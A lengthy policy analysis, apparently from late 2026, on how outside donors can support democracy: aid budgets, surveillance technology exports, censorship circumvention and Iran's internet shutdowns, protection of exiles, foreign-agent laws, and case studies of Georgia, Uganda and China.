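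In early 2026, the National Endowment for Democracy, a private foundation that Congress funds, survived two attempts by conservative lawmakers to defund it (Igoe, 2026, *Conservative push to defund US democracy org falls flat*). The smaller European Endowment for Democracy has been among the most flexible replacements, and the Global Democracy Coalition runs an emergency fund. Diplomatic Courier describes the first year as uneven adaptation more than collapse. Some projects continued because donors had already committed the money.

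The European Commission's plan to end the EU's separate democracy budget could do more lasting damage than any single national cut. The Commission proposes to spend more on foreign aid overall and to fund democracy work through its other programmes, an arrangement it says would be more flexible. Youngs and Carothers point out that the same proposal still reserves a share for climate projects. Without a reserved share of their own, democracy groups would have to compete for funding with border control and security.

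Democracies elsewhere have issued declarations but given little money. The Organization of American States gave its democracy office $5.2 million of its $92 million budget in 2025. South Korea set aside $100 million for democracy projects in Asia under President Yoon Suk Yeol, who then declared martial law in December 2024 and was removed from office. His case is a good reason to raise the money from several donors. Youngs and Carothers suggest a common fund, with managers outside the West, that could pay reformers quickly in a crisis. It could start small, since the average country in Finkel and colleagues' study received only $2.3 million a year.

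### What technology can add

Donors can also give technology, and AI has made some of it much cheaper. A court could use a language model to transcribe hearings and find similar cases, and a newspaper could use one to search thousands of leaked contracts. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, mapped such projects and called the field "diverse, fragmented, and boutique". They found that projects led by governments or technology companies tended to have larger and faster effects because these organizations have the money and staff.

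Secure government systems are a more urgent need in many countries. Criminals crippled Costa Rica's finance ministry and other agencies in a 2022 cyberattack, and the United States later gave the country $25 million for cybersecurity. Estonia offers a useful model for sharing records between agencies. Its software, X-Road, leaves each agency's data where it is and logs every request. For many of their records, citizens can look up which officials have viewed them. Other governments can use the code for free. But connecting records is also the first step towards a surveillance system like Xinjiang's, so the logs and citizens' right to see them matter as much as the connection.

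Mayors often buy "safe city" packages, which combine cameras, face matching and a police command centre, because voters are worried about crime. Outsiders who only warn against these packages leave mayors with nothing to offer voters. Better street lighting is one alternative. In a randomised trial in New York, the economist Aaron Chalfin and colleagues found that extra lights around public housing cut serious outdoor crime at night by about 36%. A city can also buy an emergency call centre and traffic cameras separately, delete footage after a few weeks, and leave out face matching.

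Tools that detect fake images, audio and text are less dependable. OpenAI withdrew its own detector of AI-written text in 2023, after reporting that it caught only 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Suppose a better tool catches 90% of fake videos and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If 100 of 10,000 election videos are fake, it flags 90 fakes and 495 genuine videos. Reporters can check the flagged videos, but a ministry with the power to delete them could remove real evidence of fraud. Detection tools should therefore go to newsrooms and fact-checkers, not to the government.

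Legal help is the cheapest form of support and should come first. Kenya passed a data protection law in 2019, after it had begun registering citizens for a new digital identity card. In 2021 its High Court stopped the rollout because officials had not first assessed the privacy risks, which the law required them to do. The government that took office the next year introduced a similar card under another name, so the ruling delayed the card and brought it scrutiny but did not settle the matter.

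### The American, European and Chinese offers

Governments choosing technology in late 2026 can get it from three main sources.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is on offer | Chips, cloud services and the strongest AI models, sold by private companies | Networks, identity systems, cybersecurity and help with laws | Complete systems, including safe cities, and open-weight AI models |
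| Price | Users usually pay by use, and the best models cost the most | Grants and cheap loans cover part of the cost, but projects can be slow | State banks often lend the money; the models are free to download |
| Conditions | Buyers must follow US export rules | Contracts often include rules on privacy and rights | Few on domestic politics, but loans often require Chinese contractors |
| Dependence | Washington or a company can cut off access | Lower for open-source software, but many systems still run on American chips and clouds | High for equipment, repairs and debt; low for a downloaded model |

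A July 2025 presidential order set up the American programme, which promotes packages of chips, models and applications with help from government lenders. Its stated aim is to reduce other countries' reliance on AI from America's adversaries, and it does not test how buyers treat their political opponents. Price is a weakness, and so is America's reliability as a supplier. A Brazilian company may now need a licence for advanced chips under the November 2026 rule, and in March 2025 Washington suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images to press its government into peace talks.

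The EU's offer comes mainly through Global Gateway, an investment plan launched in 2021 with a target of €300 billion by 2027. The offer is more useful to a government that wants good laws and public services than to one that wants a leading AI model soon.

China's offer is often the easiest to accept, because one company can build the whole system and a Chinese bank can lend the money. But a city that borrows for cameras still owes the money if they don't reduce crime, and researchers in 11 African countries found little evidence that they do. Downloading a Chinese model creates no such debt, though a government should check it for built-in censorship before using it.

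A country can combine the offers, for example by using an American model for translation, European help with its laws, and a downloaded model as a backup. Buying through a regional group could also lower the price. Small democracies rarely have the engineers to make such a combination work, so paying for a few good engineers may be the most useful technology grant.

### When a system changes hands

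Foreign suppliers have provided tools that governments used, or could use, against their critics. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei employees had helped Uganda's security services break into the messages of the opposition politician Bobi Wine, and had given similar help to officials in Zambia. Huawei denied both accounts. Ecuador bought an emergency response network from Chinese companies, and the *New York Times* found that the network's camera feeds also went to the domestic intelligence agency, which had a record of following political opponents.

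Equipment supplied to a friendly government can end up with its enemies. The United States and its allies helped Afghanistan's government collect fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of soldiers, police and civil servants. The Taliban captured some of the devices and databases in August 2021. Human Rights Watch later interviewed a former commander who said that the Taliban had detained him and scanned his eyes and fingers.

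An EU fund meant to reduce migration set aside €11.5 million to supply Niger with surveillance drones, cameras, a wiretapping centre and a phone-tracking device, according to documents that Privacy International obtained. Niger had an elected government then, but soldiers overthrew it in July 2023 and took over whatever equipment had arrived. The EU's ombudsman had already criticised the European Commission in 2022 for not properly assessing the human rights risks of such projects in Africa.

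These cases show that donors can't safely judge a gift by the government that receives it. Feldstein and Joshi report that digital repression has risen even in countries where it used to be low, including Argentina and Italy. Donors should ask what the worst plausible future government could do with the system, assuming that government will have full access to it.

A supplier could keep a remote off switch, but then the country would depend on a foreign power that might use the switch for its own ends. Whether the supplier should keep such control can depend on the type of system. Courts, election bodies and newspapers need tools that nobody abroad can turn off, and a future autocrat would gain little from inheriting a court's transcription software. Systems that identify or follow people are better rented for short periods, under a contract that ends if the government suspends elections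 or ignores its courts. Poland never owned the Pegasus spyware, so it lost little when its access ended.

Even that protection depends on a supplier willing to give up the revenue. The safest course is not to collect the data at all. An aid agency can refuse to fund face matching or a central fingerprint database, and a parliament can ban both while it still has enough votes to do so.

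## Keeping people in closed countries connected and safe

Citizens of a closed autocracy may go to prison for taking foreign money, but outsiders can still help them read blocked news, talk privately, record abuses and, if necessary, leave.

| Help | Typical cost | Reach | Main risk to users | In a total shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPNs and similar tools | Often under $1 per user for the funder | Tens of millions | Prosecution; fake tools | Stop working |
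| Satellite internet | Up to $4,000 per smuggled terminal | About 100,000 people in Iran | Arrest | Works, if the state can't jam it |
| Files sent over satellite television | Little, for homes with a dish | Potentially millions | Low, because the dish only receives | Works in one direction |
| Encrypted messaging | Free | Anyone with a phone and a connection | Police seizing an unlocked phone | Mostly stops working |
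| Offline AI models | Free to download | Anyone with a recent phone or laptop | Mistakes; built-in censorship | Work |
| Exile media | Salaries and security | Millions, if they can get round the blocks | Prosecution for sharing articles | Only broadcasts get through |
| Recording abuses | Staff and secure storage | Few people film, but courts abroad can use the files | Arrest of whoever filmed | Files wait for a connection |
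| Asylum | Housing and legal help | People who manage to leave | Reprisals against relatives | Unaffected |

### Getting round the blocks

Censors try to find and block the foreign servers that VPNs send traffic through. Psiphon, a Canadian company, makes this harder by routing Iranians' traffic through the home connections of volunteers in places like Toronto or Berlin who run its Conduit app. Each volunteer can serve about 25 people, and censors struggle to list so many home IP addresses. *Planning for the Next Iranian Internet Blackout* (O'Neil, 2026) reports that Psiphon recorded as many as 26 million daily connections from Iran at the height of the disruption in 2026.

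Iran has banned unauthorised VPNs since February 2024, and some users have received text messages threatening prosecution. TechRadar's *Firefox's built-in VPN outage in Iran* (2026) cites some estimates that roughly nine in ten Iranian internet users rely on one anyway. The VPN itself can be a bigger danger than the ban. During the 2026 shutdown, fraudulent VPNs appeared that reportedly had ties to the Iranian state, and some of them encrypted nothing. Paying for a VPN by bank card also creates a record of the buyer's name. Free VPNs that independent experts have checked are therefore safer than those sold locally, which is the best argument for public funding.

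### The Open Technology Fund

Most of that funding has come from the United States through the Open Technology Fund, a nonprofit that Congress finances through the US Agency for Global Media. The tools it supported served up to 46 million people a month in the 2024 financial year, 400% more than in 2021, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Renewing Support for the Open Technology Fund*.

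In 2025 the Trump administration ended the fund's grant. The fund then warned that its services, which had about 18 million users in Iran and 6 million in China, could go offline within weeks, according to illuminem's summary of a *Washington Post* report. The fund survived, but its funding was uncertain. In January 2026 *Internet Freedom in Iran* (2026), from Senator Lankford's office, reported that many of the groups that maintain such tools faced closure. In March a federal judge ruled that the agency had ended the grant unlawfully and that the fund must receive $43.5 million (Bloomberg Government's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026)).

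Early in 2026, the fund supplying VPNs ran short of money as demand rose from 7.5 million to 25 million users, and it said it needed $10 million to cope, according to TechRadar's *Millions of Iranians could lose access to VPNs 'as of next week'*. That is about 57 cents for each extra user. At that rate, the price of one smuggled satellite terminal would have covered around 7,000 people, though the VPNs would have stopped working once the state cut every route abroad.

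Late payments do more harm here than in most aid programmes, because people often use a working tool to download the next one. Experts warned in 2025 that it would be nearly impossible to reconnect Chinese users who lost access. A fund supported by several governments, with an emergency reserve, would protect users from policy changes in Washington.

### What free access did in Beijing

Supplying the tools is not enough if people don't want what they can reach with them. The best test is Chen and Yang's *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018). They recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities in late 2015 and set aside the 331 who already used tools to get round the firewall. They gave a random two-thirds of the others a premium tool, worth $25 a month, free for 18 months. Separately, they encouraged a random two-thirds, with or without the tool, to read foreign news for the first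 four months. They sent these students newsletters about foreign news sites, then four quizzes with answers on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Each correct quiz paid $2.50.

Free access alone had almost no effect. Of the students who received only the tool, 55% activated it, while 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account in the same lottery activated their account. About 40 of every 100 students with access alone used the tool actively, and at most two of those 40 regularly read foreign news. Fear was probably not the main reason, since small prizes changed students' behaviour, and many used the tool to watch pornography even though they knew the researchers were logging the sites they visited.

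Encouragement raised activation by 14 percentage points. The newsletters alone did little, but the quizzes got students into the habit of reading. After the quizzes ended, students in the encouraged group still spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the *New York Times* site than those with access alone, even counting students who never activated the tool. By comparison, the newspaper's American subscribers spent only about 13 minutes a week on its website. When the Panama Papers, a huge leak about offshore wealth, became news in April 2016, the encouraged students more than doubled their reading time. At the end, 23% paid to keep the tool.

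Reading foreign news also changed what students thought. Those given both the tool and the encouragement reported 21% less trust in China's government and were 64% more likely to plan to attend graduate school abroad, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*. But they were no more likely to say they would protest. If the main result is that critics emigrate, the government may benefit.

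The students were unusually privileged, and about a quarter dropped out of the surveys, though at similar rates in every group. China has also restricted VPNs more since the experiment, but the results are still strong evidence against counting downloads as success. Students could win at most $10 in the quizzes, while the tool cost $450 for 18 months at retail price, so a funder could give users a reason to read for very little extra money. Yang drew the same lesson in an interview with the American Economic Association (2019): "We need to tell people where to look."

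People spread the news only modestly. When an active reader knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. In Chen and Yang's simulation, censored news did not spread across the student population when many more students got access alone, but it did when every student got both access and encouragement.

Demand for tools that get round censorship can jump when a government blocks something people already use. After China blocked Instagram in 2014, many users got round the firewall and went on to read other blocked sites for the first time. Money for tools and spare capacity does more good in Iran, where people already want them, while programmes in China need to spend more on journalism, translation and finding an audience.

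### Iran's shutdowns

Iran cut its people off from the internet during the 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, and again for 20 days from 8 January 2026, after protests had spread across the country. The longest shutdown began on 28 February, the day the United States and Israel attacked, and lasted until 26 May. Over those 88 days connectivity stayed at about 1% of its earlier level. Iranians spent about 108 of the first 146 days of 2026 offline.

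VPNs could not help, because they reroute an existing internet connection and there was none. The number of people in Iran using Amnezia, a VPN, fell from nearly 300,000 to almost zero. Some people crossed into Turkey or Iraq to call their relatives. Others gathered near the border town of Baneh to pick up Iraqi mobile signals, until the authorities raided the place and arrested more than 50 people.

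Satellite internet was the main exception. Starlink terminals, made by Elon Musk's SpaceX, use a flat dish to connect directly to satellites. O'Neil cites estimates of 50,000 terminals serving roughly 100,000 people, or about one Iranian in 900. The true reach may be higher, because many owners shared their connections with neighbours, according to The Straits Times' *How Starlink is helping Iranians evade wartime internet blackout* (2026). The Trump administration also sent a reported 6,000 terminals after the January killings.

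Connecting 1% of Iranians, about 900,000 people, would take 450,000 satellite terminals if two people used each one. At the black-market price of $4,000 each, the terminals would cost $1.8 billion. If ten people shared each one, the cost would fall to $360 million. Teaching owners to share safely may therefore achieve more than buying more terminals.

The state disrupted the service and punished people for using it. In January a specialist at the Miaan Group, a human rights organisation, saw Starlink devices losing about 30% of their data, and 80% in some areas (The Independent's *As protests rage, Iran pulls the plug on contact with the world*). By spring, stronger military jammers could stop people from sending pictures and video. Police flew drones over rooftops to look for dishes and arrested at least 100 people for having terminals, which carries a sentence of six months to two years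 in prison. Hesam Alaedinn, a 40-year-old man arrested for using Starlink, died in custody in May after agents beat him severely.

The government also reconnected people selectively. It sold "Internet Pro" packages that cost five times as much as ordinary service and required subscribers to accept surveillance, according to Freedom House's annual survey, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026). Approved officials, businesses and influencers had unfiltered "white SIM cards". Some ordinary people had to hand over bank details and promise not to publish harmful material, and some also had to post at least 20 messages supporting the government.

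Selective internet access makes the next shutdown cheaper. The blackout cost Iran an estimated $35 million to $40 million a day in direct losses, or more than $3 billion in all. On 25 May, amid public frustration, a government task force voted nine to two to restore access. Economic damage and divisions among officials probably did more to end the shutdown than any technology from abroad. If the state can keep banks, exporters and loyal insiders online next time, fewer powerful people will press it to restore access for everyone else.

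Russia is copying the approach. During shutdowns, internet providers must keep approved services running, including the state messenger Max. A law passed in February 2026 lets Vladimir Putin order the security service to cut the internet for any reason. In March, Moscow had restricted mobile internet for 19 days. The system does not yet work well, since people found that even approved sites failed during restrictions in May.

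### What access changed in Iran

Starlink carried much of the evidence of the January killings out of the country. Van der Geest (2026), in *What Iran's Internet Shutdown Reveals About Starlink*, calls it one of the few remaining channels for news and documenting abuses. But Starlink did not stop the security forces from killing thousands of people, and it reached too few Iranians to let crowds across the country coordinate. The protests ended and the government survived. It also survived the air strikes of late February, which killed the supreme leader and senior commanders (Index on Censorship, 2026).

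The war made foreign help more dangerous for the people receiving it. Iranian authorities warned that trying to reach the global internet could count as collaborating with the enemy. In September, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a Starlink terminal at the UN General Assembly and praised it for informing Iranians, according to InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026). Gestures like this give Iranian prosecutors an argument that anyone with a dish works for Israel. Governments that supply terminals would protect users better by keeping quiet about it.

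Military use also threatens the service. In late November, Outlook India's *Iran Used Starlink In Attacks On US Forces, Leaving Elon Musk Furious* (2026) relayed a report that Iran had used the network against American forces. In Ukraine, SpaceX dealt with Russian use by letting only registered terminals connect. A similar register in Iran would identify users whom the government could then arrest.

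By early December 2026 the war was unresolved. A ceasefire agreed in June collapsed in July, and an American blockade was restricting the oil exports on which Iran's economy depends. Tehran had scheduled power cuts three times a week, and officials feared new protests on the anniversary of those in January, according to El Nuevo Día's *La guerra agrava la crisis de servicios básicos en Irán* (2026). Most global platforms remained blocked. A summer survey described in Filter.Watch's *A Fraying Connection* (2026) found that Iranians were online for about four hours a day, 39% less than the world average. In November the head of Iran's cyberspace centre said that restrictions would continue and announced a domestic satellite service to compete with Starlink, according to Report's *Iran launches domestic satellite internet project to counter Starlink* (2026).

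Iranian officials take satellite internet seriously. On 30 September a deputy communications minister said that if Starlink spread widely, the state would have to cut the electricity in a crisis instead of the internet. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) interprets the statement as an attempt to scare off buyers, since a power cut would also stop hospitals and water pumps, while Starlink terminals would keep running on batteries.

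### Preparing for the next shutdown

Many recent phones can connect directly to satellites, so people would not have to buy and hide a dish. But the satellites can serve only a small number of people in a city like Tehran, ground transmitters can jam their weak signals, and the state can link a phone's serial number to its owner. A bill in the US Senate would order a study of satellite-to-phone service and raise funding for internet freedom in Iran to at least $20 million a year for three years. The yearly minimum is about half of what the blackout cost Iran's economy each day.

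Broadcasting files over satellite television is a less ambitious option and is already possible. The group NetFreedom Pioneers sends Iranians bundles of news, videos and software this way. Viewers record a channel onto a memory stick and open the files on a computer. They can't reply, but the dish gives off no signal for the police to trace.

The same memory stick can carry an AI model. A model with 4 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about 2 gigabytes when compressed and runs on a recent phone. A user without a connection could use it to translate a foreign article or draft a legal complaint. But a small model makes mistakes, has no information about last week's arrests and may have Chinese censorship built in. Nobody should rely on it for medical or legal decisions that a person could check. Its value to dissidents is untested, so a funder should start with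 a small trial.

Encrypted messengers such as Signal protect messages in transit, but not on a phone that police force someone to unlock. Automatic deletion reduces that risk. Most of these apps also need the internet. Apps that pass messages directly between nearby phones don't, but they work only in a crowd and can reveal who was in it. In January 2024 Beijing's justice authorities announced that a local institute could identify people who had sent files through AirDrop, Apple's tool for sharing between nearby devices.

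### Exile media and evidence

Reporting by newsrooms in exile gives people a reason to get round the blocks. Russia blocked Meduza, a Russian newsroom based in Latvia, in 2022 and declared it "undesirable" in 2023, so a reader who shares its articles risks prosecution. Journalists in exile are also at risk. Iran International, a Persian-language channel in London, moved its broadcasts to Washington for several months in 2023 because of threats, and in March 2024 attackers stabbed one of its presenters outside his home. Donors should therefore pay for guards and digital security as well as reporting.

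Recordings of abuses may be useful long after an uprising fails. In January 2022, while Assad was still in power, a German court sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer, to life in prison for crimes against humanity. The evidence included photographs that a military photographer had smuggled out of Syria. But a conviction doesn't guarantee punishment. Sweden convicted a former Iranian prison official the same year, then sent him home in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

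Iran badly needs this work. The lowest count of the dead in January is about 7,000, with more than 11,000 further cases under investigation (CNTI's *Internet Shutdowns, Press Freedom and the Global Information Crisis*), and the highest is 30,000. AI-generated video makes it easier for a government to call real footage fake. Investigators can answer with the original file, which often records the time and place of filming, but those details could lead police to the person who filmed it. An archive abroad should store the original securely and publish a copy with those details removed.

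### Repression across borders

Autocratic governments also pursue critics who have left. AI makes this easier, because software can follow thousands of exiles' accounts, link an anonymous account to its owner, and map who knows whom. *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) describes such tools and a 2025 smear campaign against Rushan Abbas, a Uyghur campaigner in the United States, that included a deepfake video. The paper mixes documented cases with things governments could do, and victims have good reason not to come forward, so nobody knows how common AI tracing is. One concrete sign of it is that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts whose users had worked on code for a tool that, by their own description, reported on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services.

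Host countries have responded mainly through criminal law. In 2025 an American court sentenced two men to 25 years each for an Iranian-backed plot to kill the journalist Masih Alinejad in New York. Since July 2025 Britain has required anyone working there under the direction of the Russian or Iranian state to register or face up to five years in prison, but it left China out of the scheme's strictest tier. G7 leaders condemned transnational repression in June 2025 and promised a joint response, including training to detect digital attacks. Harrison and Wisniak think policy is still fragmented and inadequate.

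Prosecution does little about a threat from an anonymous account or a police visit to a parent back home. Exiles need a police contact who recognises these threats, and help securing their phones. Host governments should also stop helping the regimes that exiles fled. International police cooperation can pass an exile's details to those regimes, and banks' automated risk checks sometimes treat exile organisations as suspicious. A host country could require a person to review both kinds of decision.

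Secure legal status is the most important protection for exiles. In 2023 Belarus stopped renewing passports at its embassies, so exiles had to let their passports expire or risk arrest by going home to renew them. Poland and Lithuania have issued travel documents to Belarusians. By contrast, the United States deported about 100 Iranians to Iran in September 2025 under an arrangement with Tehran.

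Asylum can relieve pressure on a ruler by removing his critics, but that is no reason to refuse people in danger. A departure hurts a ruler more when the person leaving ran part of his system, as Russia's efforts to keep its IT workers suggest. A quick visa for a censor, police analyst or network engineer who wants to leave would deprive the government of skills it needs, and might bring out the only witness who can explain how the system works.

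## Choosing support for three kinds of country

Outsiders who want to help first have to work out which routes out of authoritarian rule remain open, how complete the government's control is, and which kinds of help can still reach people in the country. The answers are very different for Georgia, Uganda and China. Georgia is a backsliding democracy, Uganda is an autocracy that buys its surveillance systems abroad, and China builds its own. All three governments restrict what local groups may accept from foreigners, which limits every programme that pays people inside the country.

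### Foreign-agent laws and backlash

A foreign-agent law makes organisations that receive money from abroad register under a label implying that they serve a foreign power. Many such laws copy the one Russia passed in 2012, and to Russians the label means something close to "spy". Pousadela (2025), in a report for the civil society alliance CIVICUS, says dozens of countries now have some law of this kind, but this is a loose count that includes rules on transparency and money laundering. She names Nicaragua, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and El Salvador as countries that passed Russian-style laws between 2020 and 2025. In a more careful count, the political scientists Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries restricted foreign funding of local groups between 1993 and 2012.

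India tightened its foreign funding law in 2020, and by mid-2024 about 35,000 groups had lost permission to take foreign donations. Nicaragua's government has closed more than 5,600 organisations, roughly 80% of the total, though it used several other laws besides the one on foreign funding. In Russia, at least 30 groups had shut themselves down by 2016 to avoid the "foreign agent" label. Ethiopia's 2009 law paralysed human rights work for close to a decade.

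Some governments have repealed their laws. Ukraine did so within two weeks in January 2014, during a mass uprising, and Ethiopia did so in 2019 after a change of government. Hungary repealed its law after the EU's top court ruled against it in 2020. Protest seems to work best in the first weeks. After that, groups need a new government or a court that the ruling party doesn't control, and even a court victory may not last. Three years after the ruling, Hungary's government set up an office to investigate organisations that it accused of serving foreign interests.

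Human Rights Watch (2024) notes that foreign-agent laws appear where public life is still lively, and that hardened autocracies such as Turkmenistan hardly need them. Such a bill is therefore a sign that a country is closing but has not yet closed. Dupuy and colleagues found that governments were more likely to pass these laws when foreign aid was high and they had just faced a competitive election. Aid may partly provoke the laws, but a donor who withdraws to avoid provoking one gives the government what it wanted.

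Nobody has established when foreign backing discredits a movement. Sarah Bush and Lauren Prather surveyed voters in Georgia, Tunisia and the United States and found that the effect of foreign involvement on trust in elections depends on who is involved and which party a voter supports. Georgia's government called its critics foreign agents for more than a year, yet crowds of up to 100,000 marched against its foreign agents law in 2024. Most Georgians wanted to join the EU, so few would have held European support against the protesters. Backing from a country that is bombing the population, as in Iran, is much more dangerous for a movement.

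Donors also harm the groups they fund. ISHR, a human rights organisation in Geneva, says the American aid freeze and the Trump administration's rhetoric strengthened hostile stories about funded groups in central and eastern Europe. In December 2023 the EU proposed its own register of foreign-funded lobbying, and Georgian politicians cited it when the EU criticised their law on foreign funding. The two were quite different, and the EU later shelved its plan, but the comparison was easy to make. Donors can reduce the risk by funding election counts, courts and newsrooms instead of parties, publishing what they give, and letting local groups decide whether to mention it.

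### Georgia before and after the law

In early 2024 Georgians could still hope to vote out their government that October. Georgian Dream, the party of the billionaire Bidzina Ivanishvili, had governed since 2012, but protesters had forced it to withdraw its first foreign-agent bill within a week in March 2023. The election was the best way to remove the party from power. Outsiders could openly pay for an independent vote count, lawyers and local reporting, and the EU could offer membership.

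The withdrawn bill was already one sign of closing. Another was that the interior ministry was buying Polyface, a facial recognition system, from Papillon, a Moscow company. A 2018 contract covered an upgrade, so the system was at least six years old. Western export controls could not stop the sale because the supplier was Russian.

The EU gave up some of its influence over Georgia in December 2023, five months before parliament passed the law, by making the country a candidate when the government had not yet taken the nine steps the EU had asked for. In November 2026 the European Commission said that the steps were still undone and that the membership process had in effect stopped, according to Apsny.ge's *Еврокомиссия*.

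It is now much harder for Georgia to turn back from authoritarian rule. The opposition disputed the October 2024 election, the government put off EU membership talks, and protests spread to 37 of the country's 55 cities. The government raised the fine for blocking a road tenfold, to 5,000 lari (about $1,900). *Seen and silenced* (Global Voices, 2026), an investigation by the research group AlgorithmWatch, describes how Nino received a court summons two and a half months after a protest, after Polyface had matched her face. Supporters collected money to pay protesters' fines until the government seized the accounts.

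The investigation, which relies on interviews with protesters, goes too far in concluding that the cameras broke the protest movement. The fines, the seized accounts and new prison terms also frightened people, and tens of thousands still marched in Tbilisi in late October 2026, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Georgien*. But when fines arrive weeks later, the government needs few officers at the protest itself and can punish a crowd without asking its police to beat anyone.

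The damage to organisations is easier to measure. Only 37 of 114 community organisations active in 2024 were still working in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2026). The authorities froze the bank accounts of 12 groups, including one that had raised enough money to last until the end of 2026. By January 2026, only 385 of 3,987 non-commercial organisations had registered under the 2024 law. By late February the state had fined nobody for refusing, and had used later laws and account freezes instead.

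OC Media's *Georgia adopts new grant restrictions and bans questioning government legitimacy* reports that since March 2026 even free technical help from abroad can count as a grant that needs government approval. Breaking the rules carries up to six years in prison. The Georgian government has already rejected a British-funded project to monitor local elections.

The ruling party has also asked the Constitutional Court to ban five opposition parties that together won hundreds of thousands of votes, according to Najibullah, in *Georgia Faces New Test As Court Weighs Ban On 5 Opposition Parties*. Hearings began on 21 October and were continuing at the end of November. A separate bill would abolish the compulsory recount of five randomly chosen polling stations and limit challenges to the final result to technical errors, according to The Messenger's *The News in Brief* (2026). If the court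 bans the parties and the bill passes, the next parliamentary election, due in 2028, will offer little chance of removing the government. Mass protest and a split among the people around Ivanishvili would then be the most likely ways for it to lose power.

Direct grants are now the wrong choice unless the recipients ask for them and understand the risk. Donors can still pay for exile newsrooms, emergency visas and lawyers. More than a hundred organisations have challenged the 2024 law at the European Court of Human Rights, according to JAMnews' *Expert assesses Georgian Dream’s 2024–26 laws targeting civil society*. Georgia, unlike Russia, still belongs to the court's system. Work abroad also carries some risk, because the grant rules cover foreign organisations whose activities mainly concern Georgia.

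The EU can put pressure on Georgian officials without hurting their critics. In March 2026 it ended visa-free travel for holders of diplomatic and official passports, and the Commission plans to extend this to 2029, according to Європейська правда's *ЗМІ* (2026). Ordinary Georgians can still travel freely, and the EU should keep it that way because they are mostly on its side and some may have to leave quickly. Freezing officials' assets would hurt them more, but every member state has to agree. Orbán's government, which had blocked such sanctions, lost power in April, but by July the others had still not agreed.

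### Uganda, a customer

President Yoweri Museveni has ruled Uganda since 1986. Official results gave him 71.65% of the vote in January 2026, according to Musoke's *Data, democracy, and Uganda's 2026 elections*. Premium Times' *Ugandan President signs controversial bill to curb foreign influence, political funding* reports that at least 22 opposition members died in the crackdown before the vote, and that the government cut the internet two days before it. Elections are therefore not a realistic way out at present, but succession is, since Museveni is 82.

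His son, General Muhoozi Kainerugaba, commands the army, which makes a coup against the father less likely but gives the son a strong position when the father dies. In June 2026 soldiers seized Erias Lukwago, an opposition leader's lawyer, and Kainerugaba boasted online that he had Lukwago in a "basement", according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026). A handover within the family would probably produce another autocracy, though rivals in the army or ruling party might bargain with the opposition if they felt shut out.

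Uganda's control system is unfinished, and the government still depends heavily on soldiers, whom it sends to kidnap lawyers. The country has 5,000 smart cameras, according to Antena 3's *Experții avertizează că supravegherea în masă bazată pe inteligența artificială din Africa*, or about one for every 10,000 people. Another system is supposed to track vehicles through new number plates. In October 2026 one general in the cabinet defended it before a parliamentary committee while another questioned whether it could do so, The Independent Uganda's *Katumba, Otafiire disagree over functionality of ITMS tracking system* (2026) reports. Kisakye (2026), in *Uganda is tracking its vehicles*, points out that no law specifies who may search its records.

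Uganda's cameras came from Chinese companies and its number plates from a Russian one, so Western export controls would do little. Lenders have more influence. In spring 2026 the government proposed a law that would have made any Ugandan receiving money from abroad register as a foreign agent. After the central bank's governor warned of an "economic disaster" and the World Bank objected, parliament limited the rule to money for political purposes that advance foreign interests, according to MyJoyOnline's *Uganda's president signs contentious law meant to curb foreign influence*. Violations still carry up to 10 years in prison.

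The concession protected the remittances on which the economy depends, but it did little for opposition groups. The World Bank had less success when it stopped new lending in 2023 over a harsh anti-gay law, and it resumed lending in 2025 with the law still in force. Lenders seem to succeed when the government's finances are at risk and its officials agree with them. They could make the same financial argument against internet shutdowns, which also stop mobile payments.

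Donors can also pay for defence lawyers, independent reporting and a draft law on searches of the vehicle records, but they should not pay for a national face database or for linking the records. Help from neighbouring countries also has limits, since Uganda detained and deported Martha Karua, a former Kenyan justice minister who had come to observe Lukwago's case.

### China, a producer

Chinese voters cannot change their government, nuclear weapons rule out removing it by war, and the police can find most protesters afterwards. Change could still come from a split among insiders or a decision by future leaders to loosen control. Xi Jinping is 73 and has no public successor, but foreigners can do almost nothing about when either happens. Since 2017 foreign non-profit groups have had to register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor, so funding independent groups inside the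 country mostly puts those groups in danger.

The measures that can still affect China are limits on its access to advanced chips and to maintenance for police databases, news for people who get round the firewall, protection for exiles, and archives of abuses. They are unlikely to bring down the Communist Party, but they could keep political alternatives available if insiders begin to disagree.

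Outsiders can also try to limit the spread of Chinese surveillance systems by subsidising alternatives, but they should choose the countries carefully. Global Voices counts 11 Chinese "smart city" projects in the United Arab Emirates and seven in Saudi Arabia. Those governments want the surveillance and can afford any supplier, so a subsidy would not change their choice. A subsidised alternative is more likely to appeal to an elected mayor who mainly wants less crime.

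### Budgets, results and reasons to stop

Whether the government falls is a poor test of a programme, because an autocracy with a 3% chance of ending each year has a 14% chance of ending within five years even without outside support. The table instead uses results that a donor could check. Its budgets are rough judgements.

| Case | Yearly budget and other costs | Success by the end of 2031 | Reason to end or change the programme |
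|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, as of early 2024 | $15 million, plus the cost of enforcing EU conditions | The opposition can win an election, and an independent count confirms the result | A funding law passes: move reserves abroad before the state can freeze them |
| Georgia, late 2026 | $10 million, mostly spent abroad; worse relations with Tbilisi | The main watchdogs and newsrooms survive, and real opposition parties compete in 2028 | Police prosecute someone because of a grant, or the 2028 vote excludes the opposition |
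| Uganda | $10 million; any lending freeze would delay projects for poor people | Courts control searches of camera and vehicle records, and the internet stays on during the 2031 election | The state links its databases, or the army installs a successor: stop all help to state systems |
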